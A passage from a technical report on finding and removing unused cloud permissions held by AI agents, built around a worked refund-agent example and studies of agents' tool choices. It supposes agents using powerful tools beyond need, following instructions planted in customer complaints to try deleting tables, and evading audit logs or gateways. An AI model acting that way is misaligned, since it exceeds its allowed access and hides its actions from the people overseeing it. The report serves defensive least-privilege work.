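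Policy generation reads refused requests along with successful ones, so it can suggest permissions the role doesn't have. Unused-access analysis avoids this problem because it only examines permissions the role already holds. Suppose the shop has already removed `DeleteTable` from the refund agent, and an instruction planted in a complaint then leads the model to attempt a deletion. IAM refuses the request, but CloudTrail logs it. A policy generated from that week's logs could include `DeleteTable`, and a hurried developer might approve it. AWS advises against using generated policies for audits and directs auditors to CloudTrail, where they can see which requests failed.

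External and internal access analysis don't depend on activity. External analysis finds access from outside an account or organisation. It uses a system called Zelkova, which translates each policy into logical statements and passes them to solvers, programs that search for values that would make a statement true. If a request from outside could succeed, the analyzer reports the access, even if nobody has ever sent such a request. When the analyzer can't determine whether access is possible, AWS has it report the access anyway, because a false alarm does less harm than missing real access.

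Internal access analysis takes resources that the customer selects and finds the roles and users inside the organisation that can reach them. It includes policy types that unused-access analysis leaves out, such as boundaries and organisation-wide limits, so it determines G more accurately for those resources. If the shop selected the orders table, the result might show that the stock agent can delete it as well, which a review of the refund agent's role would not reveal. AWS applies the same kind of logical reasoning to proposed policies, to prove that a new version grants nothing the old one did not.

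AWS has since extended this method to agents. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) reported that AWS presented Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning to examine agents' access controls, at re:Invent in December 2026. AWS also previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). These could directly help with the subtraction, because agents that now share a role would each have their own record of use.

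### Google Cloud's IAM Recommender

In Google Cloud, a "role" is a named bundle of permissions. An agent there typically runs under a service account, which corresponds to a role in AWS, and an administrator gives the account one or more bundles. IAM Recommender compares the permissions in those bundles with the ones the account has used.

By default, Google's tool makes a recommendation only after it has 90 days of data, the most it can use. Administrators can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days for permissions granted at the level of a project, Google's unit for grouping resources, though Google Cloud warns that the results may be less accurate. Because of the 90-day limit, Google's tool can't cover an annual event, which AWS can do, at least in principle.

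Google counts use by permission, and one action can use more than one. Editing a virtual machine in Google's web console also uses the permission to view it, because the console displays the current settings. When a request checks which permissions an account holds on a resource, Google counts every permission listed in the request as used. A security script that runs this check under an agent's account each week could make the agent's unused permissions look active.

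After the subtraction, Google's machine-learning model restores permissions that it predicts the account will need. It bases the prediction on patterns in other users' activity, which permissions Google groups in its predefined roles, and how similar the permissions' names are. These signals should work well for common combinations, such as reading a dataset and listing its tables, but are less likely to identify a rare need specific to one shop, such as reversing a refund twice a year.

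Google's tool recommends either revoking a bundle or replacing it with a smaller one. The replacement may be a ready-made bundle, which Google maintains but which will usually include permissions the agent has not used, or a custom bundle with only the recommended permissions, which the customer has to maintain. Google stops suggesting new custom bundles once a project has 25 of them or an organisation has 100. A team that writes a separate bundle for each agent could reach the project limit with its 25th agent, and after that the tool can offer only existing bundles, which may not suit the agent.

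Cost also limits what many customers see. Recommendations about Owner, Editor and Viewer, Google's three broadest bundles of permissions, are free at the project, folder or organisation level. Recommendations about narrower bundles require a paid tier of Security Command Center, Google's counterpart to Security Hub. As at AWS, a recommendation takes effect only after an administrator accepts it.

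### Microsoft's retired and current tools

Microsoft has retired Entra Permissions Management, its dedicated product for comparing granted and used permissions across Azure, AWS and Google Cloud. It stopped selling the product to new customers in spring 2025. It first set the retirement for 1 October 2025, then moved it to 1 November (Dadzie, 2025, *Important change announcement*). Microsoft offered no direct replacement (Miller, 2025, *Entra Permissions Management to Be Retired*) and referred customers who needed all of the product's functions to Delinea, another security company. Guides that still recommend Entra Permissions Management are out of date.

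Part of this work continues in Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's tool for finding weaknesses across the same three clouds. According to *The Future of CIEM in Microsoft Defender for Cloud* (Goldstein, 2025), the tool compares assigned permissions with actual use. CIEM, or cloud infrastructure entitlement management, is the industry's name for this kind of work. Defender recommends removing inactive identities and "right-sizing" those that use few of their permissions.

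In December 2025 Microsoft announced that Defender would identify inactive identities by unused role assignments, which are grants of a permission bundle to an identity, instead of by sign-ins. The inactivity window would grow from 45 to 90 days, though Microsoft's *Identity and access security recommendations* still lists 45 days for Azure. Microsoft also dropped the Permissions Creep Index, a score for the gap between granted and used permissions.

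When Defender examines an AWS account, it uses AWS's last-accessed data, and customers can add CloudTrail's management events through a feature that Microsoft released as a preview that month. A company that uses Defender to double-check AWS's own analyzer is therefore relying on much of the same data for both checks.

Agents that work mainly with email, files and calendars in Microsoft 365 reach that data through an interface called Microsoft Graph, and a separate tool called app governance covers this access. Microsoft's *Determine your app compliance posture* describes an overview that counts apps unused for 90 days and apps that may have too many permissions. Microsoft says the tool shows which permissions ChatGPT and other AI apps hold and which they have used in the past 90 days.

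The four tools compare as follows:

| Tool | Evidence of use | Window | Detail | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS IAM Access Analyzer | Last-accessed records | 1 to 365 days; 90 by default and always 90 in Security Hub | Single actions where AWS records them, otherwise whole services | Findings and draft replacement policies |
| Google Cloud IAM Recommender | Aggregated access data, adjusted by a predictive model | Up to 90 days | Single permissions | Advice to revoke or replace a bundle |
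| Microsoft Defender for Cloud | Role assignments and activity; for AWS, last-accessed data and optional CloudTrail events | 90 days for inactive identities, under the 2025 change | Identities that are inactive or have too many permissions | Advice to remove or right-size access |
| Microsoft app governance | Use of Graph and other interfaces | 90 days | Permissions of each app | Lists of unused and possibly overprivileged apps |

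As part of its 2025 change, Microsoft stopped checking the identities of serverless programs and computing resources in AWS accounts for inactivity. If a team abandons an agent's tool on Lambda, a serverless service, and leaves its role in place, Defender may therefore never report the role as inactive. AWS's own analyzer would flag it once the window had passed.

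## Which uses does the record miss?

The refund agent's 15 findings depended on a last-use date for every action its role allows. AWS doesn't record that date for every action. The largest gap is in reading and writing data, which is most of what an agent does. These gaps usually make a role look better fitted to its agent than it is.

### Data actions

The refund agent's data actions, which read or write stored contents, include looking up orders, marking them as refunded and queuing payments. AWS keeps dates for these actions only by service, not for each action.

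The last-accessed report omits actions that AWS doesn't track. According to AWS, an action can also be missing because the role has no permission for it, so a missing entry is not evidence of an unused permission. AWS's guide to these records doesn't explain how Access Analyzer treats untracked actions in its findings. The S3 policy that AWS drafted in its example kept nearly every action for reading a stored object, which suggests that the analyzer doesn't treat untracked actions as unused if the role has used the service at all.

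If that is right, and if AWS tracks all seven of the management actions involved, the refund agent's 15 unused permissions divide like this:

| Unused permissions | What AWS's records show | In the findings? |
|---|---|---|
| `CreateTable`, `UpdateTable`, `DeleteTable`, `CreateBucket`, `DeleteBucket`, `CreateQueue`, `DeleteQueue` | No attempt at the action in 90 days | Yes, as 7 actions |
| `StartExecution`, `InvokeFunction` | No attempt to use Step Functions or Lambda in 90 days | Yes, as 2 services |
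| `PutItem`, `DeleteItem`, `BatchWriteItem`, `ConditionCheckItem`, `GetObject`, `DeleteObject` | Recent use of DynamoDB and S3 | No |

The shop would see nine results instead of 15. By luck, one of the six missing permissions is `GetObject`, which the agent needs for old warranty claims. The other five are excess. If the shop acted on all nine results, the agent could no longer delete the orders table, but `DeleteItem` would still let it delete every order in it.

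Since July 2025, AWS (2025) has published machine-readable files that list the actions its last-accessed records support. A team can compare a role's policies with these files to find which permissions need other evidence of use.

### Calls to models, agents and gateways

AWS takes its action-level dates from the management events in CloudTrail, so a call that CloudTrail classes as a data event can't have one. A call's class is hard to guess. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* lists ordinary model calls as management events but calls to agents as data events. Calls through AgentCore Gateway are also data events, according to AWS. For model calls, the class also depends on which of Bedrock's two addresses the agent uses, according to AWS's guide to the `bedrock-mantle` address.

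| Call | Purpose | CloudTrail class | Action-level date |
|---|---|---|---|
| `InvokeModel`, `Converse` | Send a prompt to a model through `bedrock-runtime` | Management | Possible |
| `CreateInference` | Send a prompt to a model through `bedrock-mantle` | Data | None |
| `InvokeAgent`, `InvokeInlineAgent` | Run an agent hosted on Bedrock | Data | None |
| `InvokeGateway` | Call a tool through AgentCore Gateway | Data | None |

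The first row says "possible" because AWS doesn't track every management event. The published files settle the question for each action.

All of these calls still have service-level dates, which some security tools rely on. Prowler's *Regular Bedrock access ensures IAM roles retain only actively used permissions* describes a check that flags any role that can use Bedrock but has not done so for 60 days. The check would flag an abandoned agent but pass one that prompts its model every day, no matter how many other Bedrock permissions that agent never uses.

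### Passed roles and refused requests

When someone sets up a program on AWS, they usually name the role it will run under. This requires `iam:PassRole`, the permission to pass that role to the service that runs the program. AWS checks this permission while handling the request to create the program, so there is no separate `PassRole` request, and last-accessed records don't track the permission.

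Overlooking `iam:PassRole` is risky because an agent that can create programs and pass roles could start a program under a more powerful role than its own and act through it. AWS's ready-made policy for full access to AgentCore includes this permission, but only for passing roles with "BedrockAgentCore" in their names to the AgentCore service. Developers need the permission to deploy agents, but an agent using a developer's role probably doesn't. The record doesn't show whether the agent has used it, so a reviewer has to search the policies for `iam:PassRole` and then look in CloudTrail for requests that set up a program under another role.

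Refused requests cause the opposite error, because AWS updates its dates for every attempt, even if it fails. Suppose an instruction hidden in a complaint leads the refund agent's model to try to delete the customers table. The role allows deletion only of the orders table, so IAM refuses. The attempt still updates the date for `DeleteTable`, so for the next 90 days the analyzer would treat the agent's dangerous permission to delete the orders table as used and leave it off the list.

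Because the analyzer doesn't read resources' own policies, removing a permission it reports as unused may not end the access. If the archive bucket's policy separately lets the refund agent delete files, removing `s3:DeleteObject` from the role will not stop the agent from deleting them.

### One bucket or all of them

An action-level record doesn't show which resources the agent used. If a role may perform an action on any of 200 storage buckets and the agent performs it on only one, the record shows the permission as used, even though the agent never used its access to the other 199.

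Let R_G(*a*) be the resources on which the role may perform action *a*, and R_U(*a*) the resources on which the agent has performed it. The record counts *a* as used if R_U(*a*) contains at least one resource. The unused reach is R_G(*a*) − R_U(*a*), and the record does not show its size.

AWS lacks even the action-level date for reading files in S3, so if an agent reads one bucket but has permission to read all of them, the unused access produces no finding. The starter toolkit's role allows reading from every bucket, and so do policies that sound much more careful. IAMTrail's *ReadOnlyAccess* analyses one such AWS policy, which a cautious team might well choose for a new agent. As of 30 October 2026, the policy contained 3,061 actions, including the right to read any file in any S3 bucket and any DynamoDB table in the account. It also allows reading stored settings, which often contain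 passwords.

For an agent with that policy, access analysis could remove whole services that the agent never used and might cut the number of allowed actions by more than 90%, but the agent could still read every customer file in the account.

### What detailed logs add, and what they cost

Finding the resources a role can access but doesn't use requires a log that records the resource in each request. CloudTrail's data events can do this for many services. The entry for an S3 read includes the bucket, file, time, role and any error, so 90 days of entries would show that the agent had read from only one bucket.

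Most teams will not have those entries when they first want them. CloudTrail doesn't log data events by default and charges extra to log them, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. The free event history doesn't include them either. A team that turns on logging today must wait 90 days for a full window.

The cost of logging depends on the number of events. Suppose the price is $0.10 per 100,000 events and the refund agent makes 20,000 data requests a day. Logging the 1.8 million events it generates over 90 days would cost $1.80. A company that logged 10 billion requests across all its systems in the same period would pay $10,000, plus the cost of storing and searching the logs. AWS lets customers choose which events to log, for example by filtering on the name of the request. For an agent with a moderate workload, cost is a weak reason not to keep a narrow log.

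The work of using the log is a better reason to hesitate before turning on data event logging. Last-accessed records don't draw on data events, so the logging won't add data actions to AWS's findings. The team has to match the logged requests to permissions itself, then subtract those from the permissions the role was granted to find the unused ones.

According to AWS's *Understanding Gateway CloudTrail Events*, AWS redacts the contents of requests and responses in the gateway's data events. A reviewer can therefore see that someone called the gateway, but not which order the agent looked up or how much it refunded.

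### Several agents, one role

Last-accessed records belong to a role. AWS's *ServiceLastAccessed* shows that AWS stores the name of the user or role that last tried to use a service, and the date of that attempt. If several agents share a role, AWS pools their activity.

When agents 1 to *n* share a role, the analysis reports G − (U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ Uₙ), the permissions that none of them has used. Suppose the shop's stock agent shares the refund agent's role and changes the orders table's capacity every Friday. The analysis then stops listing `UpdateTable` as unused, although the refund agent has never used it and has no reason to. For permissions the role already has, adding an agent can only shorten the unused list.

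CloudTrail can separate the agents if each agent's sessions have their own label. AWS (2021) added "source identity", a label for the person or program that takes on a role. The label stays in place when a program uses one role to take on another, and CloudTrail records it for most actions. A team could give each agent its own label and sort the log by label, but the last-accessed dates would still cover the role as a whole.

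A newer method can also distinguish a coding assistant's actions from those of the engineer whose computer it runs on. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a small program that supplies AWS credentials on a Mac. When an assistant such as Claude Code or Codex starts another program, it leaves a session number in that program's settings. Steele's program finds this number and sends it to a sign-in server, which puts the agent's name and session into a signed token. AWS then copies those details into CloudTrail. Steele's sample entry lists the engineer, the agent, its session and the laptop under a single role.

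A policy could use the same details to allow a request from the engineer but refuse it from the assistant. Steele treats this as an aid to investigation rather than a strong defence. An Apple feature lets the server verify that the credentials program is genuine, but an agent could still hide by starting that program without the settings that reveal it.

Gateways can also hide who made a request. Ellin (2026), in *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, describes how AgentCore Gateway can check a user's token and then drop it before calling the tool. The tool runs under its own role, so CloudTrail shows that role for every user. Ellin, whose employer, Teleport, sells the identity system in the example, proposes adding a step that copies the user's name into the tool's arguments. The post concludes that CloudTrail will then record the user, but the code it shows isn't enough,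 because passing a name to a tool doesn't change the credentials the tool uses. The tool would also have to attach the name to its AWS session.

Many organisations know that their records fall short. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. While 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data and other systems, only 49% thought they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The true share may be lower than 49%, because respondents were judging their own organisations and, on AWS, seeing every action requires logging that is off by default.

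### AWS's separate identities for agents

The feature that AWS previewed in December 2026 gives separate identities to agents and other running programs. According to 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, a Taiwanese news report based on AWS's documentation, the feature uses SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying software. AWS compares the environment a program runs in with a template, then issues a short-lived credential, which can be a signed token that lasts up to an hour or a certificate. Certificates last 12 hours by default, but administrators can shorten this to one hour.

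The preview is free and supports agents on AgentCore, the AgentCore Gateway and programs on Amazon EKS, a service for running containers. It also lets an organisation manage identities centrally across its accounts. It does not support coding assistants on laptops.

Separate credentials should make it easier to trace a request to one agent, but KBY Technologies points out that an agent running under a broad role keeps that role's access whatever its identity. KBY also noted on 2 December that it was unclear how the new identities would relate to existing roles.

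The benefit for access analysis depends on how identities map to roles. If ten agents have separate identities but still share one role, and AWS keeps its last-accessed dates by role, one agent's use of a permission will still hide the fact that the others don't use it. Neither KBY nor 林 reports any change to those dates. If each identity leads to its own role, the analyzer can examine each agent separately. But a team can already get that result by creating ten roles, so it has little reason to wait for the preview to mature.

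### Keys and grants outside the role

Some of an agent's authority isn't in its cloud role. The refund agent's role lets it read the payment company's password from Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and keys. AWS can record that the agent fetched the password, but not what the agent then does with it on the payment company's computers. Suppose the password allows 40 operations there, including changing the bank account that receives the shop's money, but the agent only issues refunds. The AWS analysis would count one permission in daily use and miss the 39 unused operations that the password allows.

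AWS's *Understanding workload identities* describes agents that use OAuth2 tokens for outside services and API keys for other companies' tools, in addition to IAM roles. OAuth is a standard for letting a program act in a person's or company's account on another service, within listed limits such as "read calendar". An API key is a secret string that identifies its holder to a service and may carry all the rights of the account that issued it. A tool server, such as an MCP server, can also hold its own credentials. The agent then needs only the right to call the server, and requests reach the outside service under the server's account instead of the agent's.

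The same subtraction works for these permissions, but the agent's owner has to compile both the granted set and the used set. The granted set comes from the scopes of the OAuth grant or the rights attached to the key. The best source for the used set is usually the outside service's own log, if it has one, because it records every request made with the key. Giving each agent its own key keeps the agents' records separate.

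If an outside service has no useful log, the owner can log outgoing calls instead. AWS added logging of individual calls to AgentCore Gateway in September 2025 (AWS, 2025). A gateway can log only the calls that pass through it, so an agent that can run commands and read the service's key could call the service directly without appearing in the gateway's log. The tool's own code can add detail by logging which agent made the call, the operation, the account or record it touched, and the result.

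Some outside services can work without a permanent key. Since November 2025, AWS (2025) has let programs exchange their IAM credentials for short-lived signed tokens that other services can check. The tokens carry details about the program that an outside service can use to limit the program's access, and administrators can audit the tokens through CloudTrail. If the refund agent's payment company accepted these tokens, the shop could delete the stored password. CloudTrail would show that the agent had obtained a token, but only the payment company could tell the shop which of the 40 operations the agent had used it for.

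## Does past use show what an agent needs?

Even with a complete AWS record of the refund agent's activity, the shop would still have to work out which permissions the agent needs. Sonrai Security's *AWS Bedrock Agent Permissions* treats a permission as unneeded if the agent hasn't used it in 60 to 90 days. Sonrai sells software that restricts unused permissions, but its threshold is close to the 90-day defaults at AWS and Google.

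The refund agent needed some permissions in its role that had no recorded use, and it used one that it didn't need. How often each happens depends on how rarely an agent needs some of its permissions and on how its model chooses tools.

### Needs that have not come up yet

Some permissions are for events that arrive at random, such as a refund that went to the wrong person. Suppose these events happen independently of one another, at an average rate of r per day, and the observation window is T days long. Divide the window into m short slices. The chance of an event in any one slice is about rT/m, so the chance of no event in the whole window is about (1 − rT/m)^m. As the slices get shorter, this approaches a simple formula:

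P(no use in T days) = exp(−rT)

For a permission that the agent uses once every 90 days on average, r is 1/90. The table gives the chance that one such permission goes unused during a window, and the chance that at least one of three does.

| Window | Misses one given permission | Misses at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 51% | 88% |
| 90 days | 37% | 75% |
| 180 days | 14% | 35% |
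| 270 days | 5% | 14% |
| 365 days | 2% | 5% |

The last column is the better guide for a whole role, because removing any one of the three permissions will eventually cause a failure. Under Sonrai's rule, a team would probably remove a permission that its agent uses about four times a year. Reducing the risk to 5% for all three takes about a year of records, which is the longest window AWS allows and four times Google's longest.

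The refund agent needed three permissions that it didn't use in 90 days. If it used each of them once every 90 days on average, the chance of all three going unused would be 5%. If it used each about once a year, the chance would be 48%. The agent therefore probably needs these permissions less often than assumed in the table, and even a 365-day window could miss them. A permission used once a year on average has the same 37% chance of going unused in that window.

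Scheduled work is much easier. Suppose a permission is for a report that runs on the first day of each quarter. Its average rate is almost the same as in the table, but the gap between runs is never longer than 92 days, so a 92-day window always catches it. A 90-day window nearly always does too, but on 30 September it would miss the last run, which was 91 days earlier, on 1 July. A team that removed the permission that day would break the report the next morning. To avoid this, a team can look up the longest gap between scheduled runs and choose a slightly longer window.

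Random events can also arrive in bursts, which makes the formula too optimistic. Suppose the shop files an average of four delivery disputes a year, but all four come at once, after a courier loses a van's load. Such losses happen about once a year, so a 90-day window has a 78% chance of containing no disputes, instead of 37%.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of excess permissions in serverless applications, criticizes log-based methods for missing code paths that have never run.

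### What a quiet record can rule out

The formula requires the rate r, which the shop doesn't know for a permission the agent has never used. The rule of three uses the number of tasks without a use to set an upper limit on that rate. If an agent uses a permission in a fraction p of its tasks, the chance of no use in n independent tasks is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

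If the refund agent handles 1,000 conversations a day, it handles 90,000 in 90 days. If a permission has no recorded use in that time, we can be 95% confident that the agent needs it in at most 1 conversation in 30,000. At this volume, that limit still allows one use every 30 days. With ten times as many conversations a day, the limit per conversation would be ten times stricter, but the limit per month would stay the same. Ninety days without a recorded use can therefore rule out a weekly need, but gives very little evidence about whether the agent needs the permission once a year.

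The 95% means that if the true rate of use were above the limit, a record with no uses would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the chance that the agent can do without the permission. The limit also applies to only one permission. To cover all 15 of the refund agent's findings at once with the same confidence, the shop would need a limit of about 5.7/n, or one use every 16 days.

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, applies to the role as a whole. The chance that the next task will use a permission that isn't in the record is roughly the number of permissions that the agent used in exactly one task, divided by the number of tasks. If one task were removed from the record at random, the chance that it contained a permission found in no other task would be about the same fraction, and the next task is in the same position as the removed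 one.

If a coding assistant has completed 2,000 tasks and used 6 of its permissions in only one task each, the estimated chance that its next task will use a new permission is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. At 50 tasks a day, that would happen about once a week, so the assistant's owner should expect regular failures after limiting the role to the permissions already used. If no permission appeared only once, the owner could be more confident that the record covered the assistant's normal work.

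Suppose the refund agent's only single-use permission was `dynamodb:Scan`, from the needless search on 19 October. The Good–Turing estimate is then one new permission per 90,000 conversations, or about one over the next 90 days. This estimate is very rough because it comes from a count of one. It also rests entirely on the model's mistake, because the method predicts what an agent will use, whether or not the agent needs it. The method is still useful for finding cases to check, since a permission used once may be either a rare need or an error, and someone can read the conversation to find out. Last-accessed dates don't include counts, so the team needs detailed logs to find these cases.

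Both methods assume that future tasks will be like past ones and that tasks are independent of each other. If a late lorry produces 300 complaints in one afternoon, those conversations are closer to one observation than to 300. Neither method covers attackers, who choose their requests deliberately.

### The trade-off in human cloud use

Researchers studied this problem in human users before AI agents were common. *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) described it as a balance between the risk of excess permissions and the effort of correcting missing ones. The paper compared three automatic ways of writing policies, using 5.2 million AWS log entries.

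Their patent application, *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System* (2020), describes methods of the same three kinds. The naive method grants each user only the permissions they used during the observation period. The second groups users with similar activity and grants each user every permission that anyone in the group used, which covers rare needs but leaves more unnecessary permissions in place. The third trains a decision tree, a program that learns a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict which permissions a user will use next.

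A team that removes every permission flagged by access analysis is essentially using the naive method. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, tested this method with observation periods from 3 to 120 days. Their data covered 16 months of work by 38 people at a software company that allowed its staff to do anything in AWS. They wrote each policy from one period and checked it against the requests in the period that followed. Longer observation periods gave people more of the permissions they went on to use, but also more that they didn't use.

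Another method also looked for patterns in the circumstances of requests, such as the user's location and software. With 30 days of logs, it allowed more of the later requests than the naive method did with 120 days. Better inference can therefore make up for a shorter record, at least for people whose work follows patterns.

A single month of the company's logs also appears to miss many of the actions users need. The average active user performed 66 different actions in the first month and 168 over the full 16 months. The difference is large, though it doesn't exactly measure missed needs because the two averages cover different numbers of people.

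Sanders and Yue left out requests from programs because these were "very consistent", which made it easy to write accurate policies from the logs. That was reasonable for the programs of 2017 and 2018. An agent is also a program, but its actions depend on a model's output, so its record may be less consistent than theirs. The study also counted a permission as correct if someone used it, or tried to, in the following period. By that standard, a second needless scan of the orders table would make the permission to scan it count as correct.

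### Permissions that agents use without needing them

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) reported the earlier finding that 6 of 11 agents chose over-privileged tools more than 30% of the time, in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wrote 544 tasks in eight areas, including databases, healthcare and business. Each task came with three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege simulated tools, and any of them could complete it. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this, because choosing a higher-privilege tool is not a mistake if the lower-privilege ones can't do the job.

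The agents had up to five turns per task. The modest tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to privilege, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the modest ones. The small open model Qwen3-8B did this in 64.9% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10%.

Errors had a large effect on these rates. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 of the 544 tasks. It switched to a powerful tool after trying one modest tool in another 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35 more. The rate in a live system will therefore depend heavily on how often the tools fail, so the 30% figure shouldn't be read as the rate for ordinary work.

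But even a low rate is enough to distort access analysis, because a single use takes a permission off the unused list. If an agent chose a needlessly powerful option first in about 0.9% of tasks, as GPT-5.2 did, it would have a 99% chance of doing so at least once in 500 similar tasks. Many live tasks won't offer such an option, so reaching that chance could take many more tasks, but an agent that handles 1,000 conversations a day will get through them quickly.

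Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to a Qwen2.5 model, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed directly at privilege worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27.0%.

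### Showing agents how powerful their tools are

An easier approach is to tell the agent how much privilege each tool has. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on the same 544 tasks. (Three of the four also wrote the paper on elastic least privilege.) They labelled every tool with a class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. One task is to change an employee's manager. The normal personnel tool is labelled "write, cost 3/10", while a tool that edits the database directly and skips the usual checks is labelled "administer, cost 8/10".

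The study tested eight models with no signal, with privilege labels in the tool descriptions, with a written instruction to follow least privilege, and with both the labels and the instruction. Agents were free to ignore the labels. In a fifth condition, the descriptions gave a response time instead of a privilege label, to check whether any extra text would have the same effect. The first call to each modest tool failed and a second call succeeded, while powerful tools always worked.

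The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent used a powerful tool. Yang and colleagues measured "early" use, meaning use before the agent had tried all three modest tools. "Any" use also includes later use.

| Model | Early: no signal | Early: labels | Early: instruction | Early: both | Any: no signal | Any: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6 | 40.6 | 29.8 | 16.2 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
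| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4 | 48.0 | 21.3 | 6.8 | 87.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 62.9 | 51.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 87.3 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 9.9 | 2.9 | 77.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 3.3 |

The labels reduced early use for every model except Claude, which had almost none to begin with. The response times did not reduce it for any model, so the information about privilege caused the reduction.

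For access analysis, though, the "any" columns are more relevant, because a permission counts as used no matter when the agent uses it. On four of the models, the labels mostly delayed the powerful tool. In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one modest tool, got an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three modest tools before using the same powerful one. With both labels and the instruction, it retried the first modest tool, which worked. The first two runs would leave the same entry for the powerful tool in a last-accessed record.

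Combining labels with the instruction also raised the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool for seven of the eight models. Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, from 18.8% to 51.1%. The exception was Llama, which often responded to an error by calling a tool that didn't exist. Claude usually tried each modest tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. The test counts that as an unfinished task, but for many real jobs an owner would want the agent to stop and report.

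Labels and an instruction take little effort and are worth adding, but they won't make the usage record a reliable list of what an agent needs. With both in place, Kimi still used a powerful tool in 57% of tasks. The test may also overstate the benefit of labels, since the costs separated modest from powerful tools perfectly in every task. In a smaller trial on two of the models, though, replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers preserved most of the effect. The tools and errors were simulated, and each condition ran only once. The eight models tested didn't include Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model that drafted the labels, so current models may do better.

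### Changes that make old records less useful

A usage record also depends on which model the agent runs. All eight models faced the same tasks and tools, but with no signal, the share of tasks involving a powerful tool ranged from 7.9% for Claude to 87.7% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. If a company replaces its agent's model, the new model may make different choices from those in the old record.

Changes to the prompt can have a similar effect. The least-privilege instruction alone cut Qwen3.5-397B's use of powerful tools from 77.2% to 53.5%. Even the irrelevant response times raised DeepSeek's use of them from 62.9% to 84.0%. Parkinson and colleagues found that this was partly because DeepSeek less often gave up without calling any tool. A developer who tidied some tool descriptions would probably not expect this to change which permissions the agent uses.

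After a change like this, the task count used in the rule of three and Good–Turing should restart from zero for any permission whose use depends on the model's choices. A team that switches models every two months will never have a 90-day record of one agent. The old record still shows how often customers ask for refunds or report broken lamps, because the customers haven't changed. It is also still good evidence for narrow tools with unchanged code, since `get_order` needs the same permission whichever model calls it, but a new tool has no record.

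Temporary failures can also distort a record of past use. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks when there were no errors, and in 70.4% when the first calls to less powerful tools failed. A short database outage could lead an agent to use permissions it doesn't need, and each would count as used for the next 90 days.

### Development activity in the window

An agent's past work often differs from its present work mainly because the past includes its development. Sonrai Security warns that if a team generates a policy from logs that include development and testing, the policy "reflects how the agent was built, not how it should run." Unused-access analysis has the same problem when the live agent keeps the role its developers used. The analysis checks whether the role has used a permission, so a developer's request counts the same as one from the live agent.

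The shop's 90-day window opened on 6 September, after the developers had finished, so their work didn't affect the results. A 180-day window would have opened on 8 June. Suppose the role was already in use by then, and that in the week ending 14 June the developers deleted the orders table, created it again and loaded it with invented orders. Suppose also that the agent reversed a mistaken refund on 2 August. The longer window would correctly count `StartExecution` as used and remove it from the findings, but it would do the same for `DeleteTable`, `CreateTable` and `BatchWriteItem`, which the agent doesn't need.

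If development has ended, waiting will clear its activity from the record. A team can ignore findings until the agent has been live for the whole period the tool checks, or give the live agent a new role at launch so that its record starts clean. With AWS's policy generation, the team can choose a start date after launch. But waiting doesn't help if developers keep testing under the live role. For example, a monthly test that deletes and rebuilds a table would keep `DeleteTable` off a list of permissions unused for 90 days.

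### Scoring the refund agent

The example specifies which permissions the agent needs, so we can score the analysis. The table compares the original 90-day result with the 180-day result.

| | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 15 | 11 |
| Findings that are correct | 12 (80%) | 9 (82%) |
| Excess permissions found | 12 of 13 (92%) | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Needed permissions wrongly flagged | 3 of 11 (27%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |

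The 90-day analysis does better than chance. Of the 15 permissions it lists as excess, 80% are in fact excess. A random list of 15 would be about 54% correct, because 13 of the role's 24 permissions are excess. The longer window wrongly lists one fewer needed permission but misses three more excess ones, including the right to delete the orders table.

Which result is better depends on how bad each kind of error is. Sanders and Yue describe a measure from 2012 that adds the number of missing permissions to λ times the number of excess ones, where λ is a chosen weight and a lower score is better. If the shop removes everything on the 90-day list, it has 3 missing permissions and 1 excess one, for a score of 3 + λ. The 180-day list gives 2 + 4λ, and removing nothing gives 13λ. The 90-day list is therefore best if an excess permission is more than a third as bad as a missing one. Removing nothing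 is best if it is less than about two-ninths as bad, and the 180-day list is best in between.

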